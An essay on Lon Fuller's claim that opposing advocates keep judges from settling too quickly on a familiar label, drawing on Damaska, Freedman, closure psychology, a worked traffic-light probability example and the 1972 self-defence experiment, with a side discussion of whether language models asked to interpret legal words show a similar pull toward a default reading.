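# Adversary presentation as a check on judging too quickly by the familiar, in human judges and AI interpreters

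## Opposing advocates, judge-led trials and machine readers of law

In adversary presentation, a separate advocate for each side presents evidence and argument to a largely passive decision-maker. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries work this way. Most courts on the European continent have traditionally followed a judge-led procedure, also called inquisitorial or nonadversary, in which the judge gathers or examines the evidence. Lawyers have disputed for well over a century which procedure comes closer to the truth. One argument for adversary presentation, made by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is that a judge working without opposing advocates tends to fit a case to a familiar pattern early and then neglect whatever contradicts it. A joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools adopted this argument in 1958.

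Fuller had human judges in mind. Some judges now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what legal words mean, and AI companies train such models to follow written principles that a person or a machine has to interpret. Fuller's worry may or may not apply to such models. An ordinary trial helps show what would have to carry over.

### One manslaughter case, tried two ways

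Suppose that a car kills a pedestrian, prosecutors charge the driver with manslaughter by reckless driving, and the only witness is a man who was waiting at the crossing. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Damaska uses a similar charge to clarify what a court has to decide, and his account of adversary and judge-led procedure shows how differently the trial would run under each.

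In a judge-led court, the man is the court's witness and belongs to neither side. A state agency has collected the evidence and, as a rule, passed everything it found to the court. The judge has therefore read a case file, or dossier, summarising what each potential witness knows. She needs it because nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case and his part in it. The lawyers may not rehearse the man beforehand, and doing so would come close to a criminal offence. At the hearing, the judge asks him to tell in his own words what he saw, and interrupts only to help him express himself, clear up a point or bring him back to the subject. Then she questions him. This can sound like conversation to an English or American observer, though some of her questions test his credibility. The lawyers may add questions afterwards, but by then little is left to ask. Once the evidence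 is complete, the prosecution and defence argue against each other, the defence speaks last, and the defendant may make a final statement.

A judge-led trial includes opposing argument, but only after the judge has read the file, framed the questions and heard the answers.

In an adversary court, one side calls the man at the crossing as its witness. Suppose it is the prosecution. A prosecutor has probably gone over his testimony with him beforehand, and in court she draws out what helps her case, such as that the car was fast and the light was red. Defence counsel then cross-examines him, either to shake his reliability or to get something useful out of him, perhaps that heavy rain made it hard to see. When the defence calls its own witnesses, the roles reverse. The judge or jury listens, and so hears the facts as two alternating one-sided accounts. A judge may ask a question that plainly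 needs an answer, but too much intervention can lead a higher court to reverse the judgment, and a judge without a case file hardly knows what to ask.

Damaska finds drawbacks in both arrangements. The judge who has read the file inevitably forms tentative hypotheses, which shape her questions and create a constant risk that she will be more receptive to answers that fit them than to answers that conflict with them. Most judges know about this risk, which reduces it but doesn't remove it. A passive listener can suspend judgment for longer because she doesn't need an early theory to run the inquiry. But she never receives information that neither side wants in evidence. Rehearsal can lead a witness to fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later to mistake the additions for things he saw. Cross-examination can make a reliable witness look doubtful. The listener may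 also need a particular question answered before the story makes sense to her, and if she is a juror, she cannot ask it. Damaska declines to say which arrangement is better, and he notes that much of what even experimental psychologists believed about the file-reading judge was intuition.

Comparing whole countries would not settle the question. In his view, how witnesses are examined is a small difference compared with others that usually accompany it, such as who decides which facts are in dispute and whether one agency or two rival parties collect the evidence. Countries also did not divide neatly by how they examined witnesses. When he wrote, Spain and the Scandinavian countries let the parties examine witnesses, while Germany's code had permitted cross-examination since 1877 but German lawyers did not use it.

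### Premature closure

The judge with the file risks premature closure, which means settling on an answer before considering the available material and then giving contrary material too little weight.

The term is also common in medicine, for a frequent error in diagnosis, but medical writers tend to define it more narrowly. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, for instance, limits it to stopping the diagnostic process before all the information has been gathered or verified. It lists anchoring (refusing to move on from one feature of the first consultation) and confirmation bias (ignoring evidence against the initial diagnosis) separately. The wider sense suits a courtroom better, because a doctor who has made up her mind can stop ordering tests, while a judge who has done so must still sit through the rest of the trial, and her early conclusion distorts how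 she hears it.

The medical evidence suggests that the problem is real and that timing matters. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* summarises an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Cognitive faults, meaning faults of knowledge, data gathering or reasoning, contributed to about three quarters of the cases, and premature closure was the most common of these faults. A randomised experiment, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, found that biasing information reduced the time participants spent processing a case only when it came early. On the experimenters' account, the misleading information inspires confidence in a first hypothesis, and that confidence causes premature closure by ending the search. If judges are like medical students in this respect, what they read first matters a great deal.

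Medical researchers can sometimes check a diagnosis against an autopsy, but verdicts in real trials are harder to check because, as Damaska points out, it is very hard to establish what actually happened. He therefore looked to simulated trials for evidence.

### Facts, categories and words

"Judging" is a loose word, and the case of the driver contains several different jobs that go by that name.

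Somebody has to find out what happened: how fast the car was going, what the signal showed, who was at the wheel. Damaska calls these external facts. A court mostly infers internal facts, such as what the driver knew and intended, from the external ones. A finding about either kind is true or false in the everyday sense.

Now suppose everyone agrees that the driver went through a changing light, in the rain, well above the speed limit. More testimony can't settle whether that was reckless, because the court has to decide which legal category the facts fall under. Such a decision is correct or incorrect within a framework of legal rules, and Damaska distinguishes this kind of correctness from truth.

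Before anyone can classify the driving as reckless, they must settle what "reckless" means. If the statute leaves it undefined, it might require that the driver knew of the danger, or only that a careful driver would have known. That dispute is about the words of the rule, and the answer will apply to later drivers too. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A term is ambiguous when it has several discrete meanings and the interpreter must choose one. It is vague when its meaning is clear enough but its boundary is not, so the difficulty lies in applying it. Their legal example is an ambulance that enters a park where an ordinance bans vehicles. Nobody disputes what an ambulance is or where it drove. If "vehicle" means anything with wheels and a motor, the ban covers the ambulance; if it means ordinary traffic, perhaps not.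 Under either meaning, "vehicle" may still be vague when applied to a child's electric scooter.

In practice these jobs overlap. Damaska reports a common view among sophisticated continental scholars that a judge cannot tell which facts matter until she has at least tentatively chosen a rule, and often cannot understand the rule until she has related it to the facts. On this view, she goes back and forth between the two.

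The separation of fact from law still matters. Damaska confines his inquiry to facts because, he argues, presenting evidence serves to establish factual propositions rather than to show that legal reasoning is right. A new witness can surprise a judge and overturn the theory of the case. It is less clear what could overturn a reading of a word. Another passage of the same text might, or a rival meaning argued by a lawyer who needs it to win. Whether such challenges work as opposing evidence is supposed to is an open question, and we cannot assume the answer from a study of witnesses.

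### Founding texts

A founding text is a constitution, charter or basic rule set from which other decisions draw their authority. For example, a statute counts as law because a national constitution gives the legislature power to enact it, and in many countries a court can set aside a statute that conflicts with the constitution. Decisions within a university or club similarly draw their authority from its charter.

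Drafters of founding texts favour broad words, partly because they cannot foresee future cases and partly because broad words let people who disagree sign the same document. This leaves several readings open, and an authoritative reader's choice among them affects everything that depends on the text. Settling too early on one reading would therefore do more harm than the same mistake about one driver's speed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how precedent constrains later courts, and how some judges respond by deciding only the dispute in front of them and leaving the larger question for later.

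AI companies have begun to write texts of this kind for their models. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model critiques its own outputs against a list of written principles. The principles must be general to cover every conversation, so they rely on words like "harmful" and "biased". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that giving a model such words amounts to letting it choose among their reasonable meanings.

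### How a language model comes to give an interpretation

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps for lawyers. The model starts with random internal numbers, called weights, and its predictions are useless. Developers then run it on a vast quantity of text and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. After "the right to bear", for example, the model learns to give "arms" a high probability and "umbrellas" almost none. Further training on examples of instructions with good responses, and on ratings of responses, makes the model more likely to produce the sort of answer that raters like. To produce a reply, the software takes the prompt, uses the model's probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text and repeats.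 In a chatbot, the prompt includes instructions from the company that the user never sees. Changing the prompt or the method of picking words can produce a quite different text.

A model's answer to "What does 'vehicle' mean in this ordinance?" is therefore a likely continuation of that question, given the model's training and the prompt. The model may answer without considering rival meanings, even if it generates intermediate reasoning first, as many current models do. The default reading is the interpretation a model gives when the prompt prescribes no interpretive method and contains no rival interpretation. An opposing reading is a rival interpretation of the same words, argued for by someone with the task of defending it or a motive to do so. Adding an opposing reading to the prompt will change how likely each answer is, but won't necessarily make a better answer more likely.

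Waldon and colleagues list courts in Colombia, India and Pakistan that have already used chatbots in interpreting law. A well-documented American example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a 2024 case before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, a girl was hurt on it, and his insurance covered the work only if it was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom, who wrote a separate opinion about the word, found that the dictionaries gave no single criterion. Photographs of the site made him feel that this was not landscaping, but he could not justify the feeling and did not trust it. So his clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning. Its definition covered practical as well as decorative changes to land, and mentioned paths and fences. Newsom was wary of embracing it because it matched his own sense of the word. When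 asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes, while Google's chatbot, then named Bard, was more equivocal.

The court instead decided the case on Snell's insurance application, which Alabama law made part of the policy. Snell had stated in it that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Newsom gave only "a pretty firm 'maybe'" on whether language models might be useful in reading legal texts.

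As evidence of what a word means, a couple of questions to two chatbots is thin, and Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, have since found that slight changes to the format of a question can reverse a model's conclusion. The objection from Gur-Arieh and colleagues would stand even if the answers were stable. "Landscaping" has several reasonable meanings, the dispute turned on which to choose, and a flat yes drops the others from view. (ChatGPT's actual words were that the trampoline "can be considered" part of landscaping, which is a little softer than they allow.)

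Two sets of lawyers had argued over the disputed word in the insurance policy before Newsom's clerk put the question to a model. If a model interprets a constitution without opposing lawyers, there is only its default reading. Is the pull towards that reading the failure Fuller described in judges, committing early to the familiar and then neglecting what contradicts it? If so, would an opposing reading correct it, as opposing advocates are supposed to correct a judge?

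## The argument of the 1958 report, step by step

In 1952 the American Bar Association, the main national body of American lawyers, and the Association of American Law Schools set up a Joint Conference on Professional Responsibility. Its members wanted to explain to students, lawyers and the public what a lawyer's duties are. But discussions with philosophers and theologians kept breaking down over the adversary system, in which lawyers argue for whoever hires them. Law students felt uneasy about it too, and practising lawyers often had no good answer when a layman called them hired mouthpieces. So the conference decided to begin with a reasoned account of what lawyers owe to clients and courts under that system. Fuller, who taught at Harvard Law School, and John D. Randall, a practising lawyer from Iowa, chaired the conference together. The American Bar Association's journal printed the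 conference's report, *Professional Responsibility: Report of the Joint Conference*, in 1958.

Fuller and Randall were therefore defending advocacy to people who doubted it. They relied on what they took to be common experience and cited no experiments. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, credits the argument about premature judgment to Fuller himself and treats the conference as having adopted it. He adds that the overwhelming majority of American lawyers and judges undoubtedly share Fuller's view, from intuition and practical experience. He is probably right that most of them agree, but they have spent their careers in adversary courts.

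Fuller restated the argument in "The Adversary System", one of a series of talks that Harvard law teachers broadcast to foreign audiences around 1960. He also argued there that a guilty person should be defended vigorously to keep society's procedure for condemning its members sound, a reason that would hold even if judges never misread a case.

Fuller first circulated a longer essay, *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978), at Harvard in 1957, a year before the conference's report appeared, and revised it in 1959 and 1961. The essay considers the view that adjudication requires only a judge before whom the parties can appear. On that view, a hearing would still count as adjudication if a litigant offered no argument or agreed that the judge should throw dice. Fuller held instead that what distinguishes adjudication is the way the parties take part, by presenting proofs and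 reasoned arguments. That claim concerns what a fair hearing is, whereas the 1958 argument concerns how judges make mistakes, so evidence can support or undermine the 1958 argument.

### From a tentative theory to a fixed one

According to Fuller, a judge who hears a case without lawyers arguing for the two sides needs a tentative theory of the case from the start, which he calls a preliminary diagnosis. Without one, she has no standard for telling which testimony is relevant. For example, if a driver is on trial for killing a pedestrian at a crossing and the judge thinks of the death as an accident in bad weather, she will want to hear about the rain and the brakes. If she suspects that the driver knew the dead man, an old quarrel between them becomes relevant and the rain matters less.

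This is the most secure step in the argument, and Damaska made much the same point about the judge who has to question witnesses. But it shows only that a judge needs some theory. Nothing so far prevents her from holding two theories and treating as relevant whatever bears on either.

The next step explains why the judge usually settles on one. Early on, a familiar pattern seems to emerge from the evidence, and "an accustomed label is waiting for the case". The judge assigns the label without waiting for further proof. In Fuller's account, the label comes from the judge's earlier cases, so a judge who has tried many drivers for jumping red lights will soon recognise another one.

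A judge who goes by the familiar label will often be right. If nine out of ten cases that seem to fit the label do fit it, she would make more mistakes by ignoring it. The habit can do harm in the tenth case, so the total harm depends on how many unusual cases reach the court and how soon something unusual about them becomes apparent. Neither Fuller nor Randall tried to estimate this.

If familiarity leads judges to decide too quickly, experience should make the problem worse, at least in part. Some American judges have thought so. Freedman cites Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote (borrowing from a well-known book on juries) that jurors' inexperience is an asset because it gives them a fresh perception of each trial, free of the stereotypes said to infect the judicial eye. Researchers could test whether, as Fuller's account implies, a veteran judge is quicker than a novice to put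 the usual label on an unusual case.

Fuller then says, in one sentence, that the preliminary diagnosis "makes a strong imprint on the mind" and that the judge receives whatever runs counter to it "with diverted attention". These are separate effects, since a judge could cling to her first theory and still listen closely to the other side, looking for a way to rebut it. Diverted attention could mean that she fails to notice the contrary fact, notices it but gives it little weight, or explains it away. Each of these would help her keep her first theory, but an advocate would have to respond differently, by repeating the fact in the first case, saying why it matters in the second, and attacking the explanation in the third.

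The loss of attention also has to be uneven, with the judge taking in less of the evidence against an early conclusion than of the evidence for it. A tired judge who takes in less of everything will make mistakes too, but not the kind Fuller was describing.

Fuller says that the early label need not come from impatience, prejudice or mental sloth, and often comes from an understandable wish to give the hearing some order and coherence. If he is right, appointing more conscientious judges would not solve the problem, since a conscientious judge may want order more than anyone. The failure would also be hard to detect, because showing that a judge was patient, honest and hard-working would not rule it out.

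### How advocates are supposed to help

Fuller and Randall's remedy is to have a lawyer argue for each side. The lawyers' opposing interpretations keep the classification of the case open, which leaves time to explore what is peculiar about it.

Fuller and Randall argue that without advocates, the judge would have to represent both litigants as well as judge between them, and play each part to the full. To build the best case for the driver, she would have to set aside her neutrality and sympathise with him strongly enough to find everything that could be said on his behalf. She would then have to do the same for the prosecution. Finally, she would have to become neutral again and distrust both sets of arguments, although they were the best she could produce. Fuller and Randall doubt that anyone can play all these parts at once.

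The report gives a further reason, based on preparation for the hearing. A lawyer comes to court knowing that his evidence may prove inadequate, and absorbing that disappointment is part of his job. A judge who has planned the inquiry herself has no such protection. If an unexpected answer shows that she planned it badly, she will be tempted to keep the hearing within the limits she set, and it may become a public confirmation of what she had already decided in private. Here the judge sticks to her theory because she has committed herself to it. The theory may never have been familiar, so this explanation of a closed mind differs somewhat from the first.

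When a case is held open between two interpretations, the correct one may be a third. Freedman found this objection in the work of the legal scholar Peter Brett. He replies that often there are only two possibilities (either this man had the gun or he didn't) and that procedure allows for more when a case needs them. In a crash involving faulty brakes, for example, the court might hear claims against the driver, the mechanic who repaired the brakes, the manufacturer that designed them, the firm that supplied them with a hidden defect, and the injured person. This reply is fair as long as each possible account has a party with a reason to present it. If the truth would embarrass everyone in the courtroom equally, no one has a reason to present it, and the opposing advocates will leave the court choosing between two wrong answers.

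### The four marks

Fuller described something narrower than premature closure in general. He said where the early answer comes from and what would correct it, and his premises yield a test with four marks:

1. The person adopts a label for the case early, before considering the available material.
2. The person adopts that label because it is familiar.
3. The person then discounts material that runs against the label.
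4. Opposing presentation reduces the resulting error.

A judge has labeled a case too early if she settled on the label while material that could have changed her answer was still to come. Speed alone doesn't show this, since some cases are simple and an experienced judge may have seen all she needs.

People may stick to the first account they hear, whether or not it is familiar. To separate this effect from that of familiarity, one could give two groups the same evidence in opposite orders. If each group favours the account it heard first, order explains the preference. If both favour the more ordinary account, that looks more like the failure Fuller described. A judge who takes her theory from a police file, or from a dislike of the defendant, may also close her mind too soon, but not for the reason Fuller gave.

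Discounting has to mean giving evidence less weight than it deserves, because much contrary evidence is weak and a good judge will say so. The clearest sign of discounting is that people who have adopted one label give the same fact less weight than people who have adopted another.

The mark about opposing presentation differs from the others because it concerns the remedy. A person could show all the other marks of judging too quickly and still not improve after hearing the opposing argument. A changed answer or lower confidence is not enough to show improvement, since a bad argument can produce both. The error has to shrink, and checking this requires knowing the right answer, or at least how strong the evidence was.

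### An illustration with fifty facts

The following numbers are invented to show how large an effect a mild bias could have. Suppose the pedestrian's family sues the driver for damages, and the only open question is whether his light was red or green. The court hears 25 facts that point to red and 25 that point to green. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, meaning the fact is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the answer it favours is true as it is if that answer is false. Assume that no fact merely repeats another and that the judge starts with no leaning.

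She starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the light was red. She multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each fact that favours red and divides them by 1.2 for each fact that favours green. After all 50 facts the odds are even again, so the probability that the light was red is 50 per cent.

Now suppose that she recognises the usual story of a driver jumping a light, and from the outset counts every contrary fact at 80 per cent of its weight. Weights of this kind add up on a logarithmic scale, so 80 per cent of the weight of 1.2 is 1.2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.157. She still multiplies by 1.2 for each of the 25 facts that favour red, but she divides by only 1.157 for each of the 25 that favour green:

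odds = 1.2²⁵ ÷ 1.2²⁰ = 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49

Odds of 2.49 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 71 per cent. In an American civil case the family generally needs to show only that its account is more likely than not, so it would now win even though the evidence is perfectly balanced. A criminal court should still acquit, since 71 per cent is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the judge had instead recognised the familiar story of a pedestrian stepping out without looking, she would have put the probability of the family's account at 29 per cent after hearing the same 50 facts.

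More evidence makes this worse. With five facts on each side, the same discount takes her only to about 55 per cent, but with a hundred on each side it takes her to more than 97, because the true weights cancel out while the small distortions add up. A long and thorough trial therefore does not protect against a judge who leans slightly throughout.

Opposing advocates could intervene at three points. They could delay the label, so that the judge weighs more of the evidence before she has a favourite. They could restore the weight of the contrary facts by explaining why they matter. Or they could supply facts nobody would otherwise have found. The table shows what each change would do in the example.

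| What happens to the 25 facts favouring green | Odds for red | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| All count fully | 1.00 | 50% |
| All count at 80 per cent | 2.49 | 71% |
| The first 20 count fully; the judge then adopts the label and counts the last five at 80 per cent | 1.20 | 55% |
| All count at 90 per cent, because an advocate has restored half the lost weight | 1.58 | 61% |
| Five never reach the court, and the other 20 count fully | 2.49 | 71% |
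| Five never reach the court, and the other 20 count at 80 per cent | 5.16 | 84% |

A judge who hears all the facts but gives the contrary ones a fifth less weight reaches the same result as a fair-minded judge who never hears a fifth of the contrary facts. Someone who sees only their verdicts can't tell them apart, but they need different help. Finding the five missing facts fully corrects the fair-minded judge's error, while the judge in the last row, who has both problems, would still be at 71 per cent.

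### The judge's mind and the advocate's incentive

These two kinds of help correspond to two claims that defenders of adversary procedure often treat as one, but Freedman separates them. He says Fuller was concerned that the fact-finder develops a working hypothesis and unconsciously commits to it too early. Freedman's own claim, made in 1970, was that the most effective way to determine the truth is to make a skilled advocate for each side responsible for investigating and presenting the facts from a partisan perspective. Each advocate then has an incentive to find everything that helps his client, and the fact-finder receives all the facts.

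The idea was older than Freedman's version. Barrett (1962), in *The Adversary System and the Ethics of Advocacy*, wrote that the system rests on the pragmatic assumption that a court is somewhat more likely to learn the truth if both sides do all they can to show it the evidence and law that favour them. He also recalled the historian Macaulay's remark that we get the fairest decision "when two men argue as unfairly as possible on opposite sides", because then no important consideration will escape notice. This argument requires no particular view of how judges think, and could hold even for a judge who weighed everything perfectly, because she still could not consider evidence or law that nobody had found.

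The two claims also support different reforms. If the incentive claim alone were true, partisan lawyers could collect the evidence and give it to a judge to read, without opposing arguments at the hearing. If Fuller's claim alone were true, a neutral agency could do all the investigating, as long as separate people then argued for each interpretation in front of the judge.

Freedman thinks a 1973 experiment by E. Allan Lind and colleagues at the University of North Carolina tends to confirm both. The experimenters compared people investigating a case for the court with people investigating it for one side. The court's investigators tended to stop searching once they felt confident, before all the available evidence was in. Partisan investigators did the same to a lesser degree, except that when the early evidence went against their client, they searched significantly harder than the court's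 investigators did. The researchers were surprised that a lawyer who faced an adversarial opponent also reported more facts that hurt her own client.

This finding supports the incentive claim fairly directly, but it supports Fuller less strongly than Freedman suggests. As he reports it, the finding shows that confident people stop searching early, which is a form of settling too soon. It doesn't show that anyone settled because the case looked familiar, or gave too little weight to contrary facts already in hand.

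The losing side's extra effort could even mislead the court, by making a weak case look as strong as its opponent's. In the traffic light example, suppose that 30 of the available facts favour red and 20 favour green. A court that heard them all and weighed them fairly would put the probability of red at 86 per cent. But if the family's lawyer feels confident and stops after finding 20 facts for red, while the driver's worried lawyer finds all 20 for green, the court hears the same number on each side. Freedman doesn't think that such experiments prove that adversary procedure is the better route to the truth. He claims only that they give no reason to prefer the judge-led search.

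### Closure and coherence in later psychology

Psychologists later described tendencies close to the ones Fuller, a lawyer, had in mind. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated Closing of the Mind*, studied the "need for cognitive closure", the desire for any definite answer to a question over confusion and ambiguity. They divided its effects into "seizing", taking up an answer quickly, and "freezing", holding on to it afterwards. Fuller's early label resembles seizing, and his strong imprint resembles freezing. His judge who longs for an orderly hearing has a motive much like the need for closure.

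Fuller calls judging too quickly by the familiar a "natural human tendency", whereas Kruglanski and Webster found that the need for closure varies with the situation. Noise, fatigue and time pressure increase it, and people feel it less when they expect to justify their judgment. Familiarity is also less central to their account, since a person who badly wants an answer may seize on any available one.

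One of the reviewed experiments bears directly on advocates. Participants discussed a lawsuit with a partner who disagreed with them, some of them in a room with a noisy printer. The noise made people harder to persuade if they already had information to base an opinion on, and easier to persuade if they had none. If judges behave the same way, an opposing argument will help most before the judge settles on a view, and a hurried judge who has heard nothing yet may accept whatever the first lawyer tells her.

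Barrett contrasts the judge with the scientist, who can test a hypothesis for years and leave the work to successors. A lawsuit has to end, with the material at hand, so that the people involved can return to their lives. A judge who never settled on an answer would be failing at her job, so "too early" has to mean before she has considered evidence she still could have.

Dan Simon, a legal scholar who works with psychologists, gives a different explanation of how a judge's view of a case becomes fixed. In *A Third View of the Black Box* (2004) he argues that people reach hard decisions by making the evidence cohere. The facts move them towards a conclusion, and as they begin to lean that way, they come to see the facts that support it as stronger and the facts against it as weaker, until mixed evidence looks one-sided.

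He had tested this with the psychologist Keith Holyoak. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Simon asked people to decide a libel suit that a software company had brought against an investor over a message on an internet bulletin board. Before seeing the case, the participants rated general arguments, including whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. They split over the verdict, but both groups changed their ratings of the separate arguments to favor the side they chose, and their ratings began to shift before they reached a final decision.

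This is good evidence for something like discounting. It suggests that discounting doesn't require familiarity, since people who had read the same unusual case ended up with opposite and equally tidy views of it. It also raises doubts about how much delay helps. In the table above, a judge who heard 20 contrary facts before adopting a label ended up at only 55 per cent, because those facts kept the weight she first gave them. If Simon is right, she would mark down those earlier facts along with the later ones once she began to lean, and much of the benefit of waiting would disappear.

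Holyoak and Simon's participants had also read arguments for both sides, and their views shifted anyway, so opposing arguments don't prevent the effect. Finding out whether they make it smaller would take a comparison with people who had read only one side's arguments or none. Written arguments may also be a weaker check than two lawyers who can answer each other and notice when the judge has stopped listening.

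### "The only effective means"

Fuller and Randall concluded that adversary presentation "seems the only effective means" of combating the tendency to judge too swiftly by the familiar. This conclusion includes two claims, that adversary presentation works and that nothing else does. The premises about the judge's mind are not enough to establish either, because they describe a fault but not which remedies would correct it.

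To justify calling adversary presentation the "only" check on judging too quickly, Fuller and Randall needed to rule out every alternative. The closest they came was to claim that one person cannot play both advocates and the judge. If true, this counts against a judge who works alone and argues both sides in her head, but not against arrangements in which several people share the work without being lawyers for the parties. Barrett gives the example of the Catholic Church, which traditionally appoints an official, popularly known as the devil's advocate, to prepare every possible argument, however slight, against a candidate for sainthood. He has no client, and the inquiry is otherwise nothing like an American trial. Freedman describes a proposal that would go further, in which lawyers on the court's own staff would each investigate and present an assigned side. A conference made up mostly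 of lawyers and judges discussed the proposal and dropped it. Those attending feared that separating advocates from clients might lead to something worse, but the judge would still have heard two people argue for opposite interpretations.

The argument's force therefore depends on how broadly "adversary presentation" is defined. If it includes the devil's advocate and the court's own lawyers, the claim is close to saying that a judge needs to hear the other side from someone other than herself. That is plausible, but it gives no special support to American trial procedure. If it means partisan lawyers who owe their loyalty to the parties and argue before a largely passive judge, the claim does support that procedure, but the premise about playing several parts no longer establishes the claim.

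"Effective" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the traffic-light example, an advocate who restored half the lost weight would bring the judge from 71 per cent down to 61, an improvement that still lets the family win a case it should lose. If a remedy must remove the whole error to count as effective, advocates may fail the test along with everything else. If partial help is enough, a judge who writes out the losing side's best case before deciding might also pass. The same standard must apply to advocates and to the alternatives.

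The argument also has an internal difficulty. Fuller starts from the premise that nobody can judge relevance without a tentative theory. But judges in adversary courts also have to rule on relevance whenever one lawyer objects to another's question, so they need tentative theories too. Advocates cannot remove that need, but at best they give the judge two theories, each with someone to defend it, and let her wait longer before choosing.

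The American Bar Association later dropped the word "only". It adopted its Model Code of Professional Responsibility on August 12, 1969, according to its *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*. The passage of the code reproduced in *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client* repeats Fuller's phrase about judging too swiftly almost word for word, but states that an adversary presentation "counters" the tendency. It adds that the advocate's zealous preparation enables the tribunal to come to the hearing with an open and neutral mind. The new wording makes no claim about other remedies. It also omits "seems", and so expresses more certainty than Fuller and Randall did that advocates correct the error. The first attempt to test this in a laboratory came in 1972.

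## The 1972 experiment on biased decision-makers and its critics

Psychologist John Thibaut and law professor Laurens Walker, both at the University of North Carolina, and graduate student E. Allan Lind tested Fuller's argument in an experiment published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1972. Following Fuller, they defined bias as the tendency to judge too swiftly by the familiar, and they asked whether people would resist it better after hearing two opposed presenters than after hearing one. Freedman quotes their conclusion that the adversary mode "apparently counteracts judge or juror bias in favor of a given outcome". He agrees with them about Fuller but thinks that Damaska and Brett destroyed the usefulness of the study. Whether he is right about that depends on what the participants heard and what they had to decide.

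### A stabbing in a tavern

In the case, one man attacked another in a tavern, and the man who was attacked fought back and was charged with a crime. The only issue was whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) used a very similar case a year later. In that version, Adams and Zemp, friends for years, had begun to gamble heavily together and met at a tavern to talk about it. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw an object toward him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

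In the 1972 experiment, panels of college students heard 50 short factual statements. The researchers had used a rating technique to produce 25 that suggested the force was justified and 25 that suggested it was not. They also gave the students two alternative legal standards. Under the first, a person repelling an attack may use no more force than he thinks necessary, and under the second, no more than a reasonable person would think necessary in the circumstances.

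Diamond and Zeisel explain how the researchers biased half of the students in *Procedural Justice*, their 1977 review of the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments. The experimenters read these students a series of cases, in most of which the kind of act in question turned out to be unlawful. This is closer to Fuller's theory than the word "bias" suggests. Fuller's judge takes her label from earlier cases, and these students came to the trial having heard a few earlier cases, most of which had the same label. But the experimenters had supplied that label, whereas Fuller's judge recognises a familiar pattern in the evidence herself.

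In the version meant to represent adversary procedure, two students sat at separate tables marked "prosecution" and "defense". One read out the 25 statements that hurt the defendant, and the other read out the 25 that helped him. In the nonadversary version, one person read out all 50, still grouped by side. The researchers also varied which side's statements came first. In both versions, the decision-makers only listened.

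### The verdicts and the halfway readings

The number of presenters made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts of unbiased students. Biased students gave significantly more guilty verdicts with one presenter than with two. Damaska's detailed account of the experiment gives the direction of this difference but not its size, and a statistically significant difference can still be small.

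The pattern suggests that two presenters counteract a bias and do not simply make people lenient. If they made everyone more lenient, the unbiased students should have acquitted more often too. (A result that falls short of significance doesn't prove that there was no effect, so the inference is a loose one.)

The researchers also measured opinions partway through. The gap between the two formats was widest among biased students who had so far heard only the incriminating statements. These students leaned further towards guilt when they heard the statements from a single presenter than when they heard them from a prosecutor.

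These halfway readings are harder to interpret than the verdicts, because a student who has heard nothing but 25 incriminating statements ought to lean towards guilt. If each statement had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, like a fact in the traffic-light example, a perfectly fair listener would put the probability of guilt at about 99 per cent. Students who could see a table marked "defense" knew that another set of facts was coming, which students with one presenter may not have known, so the sign could account for some of the resistance.

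Diamond and Zeisel offer the related explanation that people discount what an advocate says because they expect him to be partial, but listen less critically to a single presenter because they expect him to be balanced. This fits the halfway readings well but the final verdicts less well. If a student discounted both advocates equally, the two discounts would cancel out and the student would keep the original expectation of guilt. Explaining the verdicts requires a more specific assumption, such as that biased students accept incriminating facts too readily from a neutral presenter but check them when they come from a prosecutor.

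Strong leanings halfway through a trial also need not last. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which the experimenters asked jurors for a non-binding leaning after half of the evidence. Jurors who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned strongly towards conviction. After hearing all the evidence, 32 per cent of those who got the incriminating half first convicted, compared with 40 per cent of those who got a balanced presentation. If an early theory makes a strong imprint, as Fuller said, the group that heard the incriminating half first should have convicted more often. But these jurors had drawn their early view from the evidence rather than from familiar cases, so Fuller could reply that they never had the kind of label that worried him.

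### Damaska's objections

Damaska did not dispute the findings. He disputed what they were findings about.

Damaska began with the 50 statements. Nobody testified in the experiment, and nothing in the published description suggested that the students should doubt what they heard. They drew a legal conclusion from established facts. Under the subjective standard they also had to infer what the defendant had believed, again without testimony. To Damaska this looked more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence. He noted that even this comparison was generous, because a judge hearing closing arguments, unlike the students, doesn't have to assume that the advocates have their facts right.

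If Damaska is right, the experiment has less to do with witnesses and more to do with legal texts than its designers intended. The students knew what the defendant had done and had to decide whether it counted as lawful self-defence. That is closer to interpreting a rule than to finding out how fast a car was going. The rule they received was also ambiguous, because the word "or" left it unclear whether the subjective or the objective standard governed. A man who honestly but unreasonably thinks he must stab his attacker passes the first and fails the second. Some students may therefore have had to choose a meaning before they could reach a verdict. But the presenters only read out facts and didn't argue for either meaning, so the experiment doesn't show that hearing rival readings of a rule helps people to choose between them.

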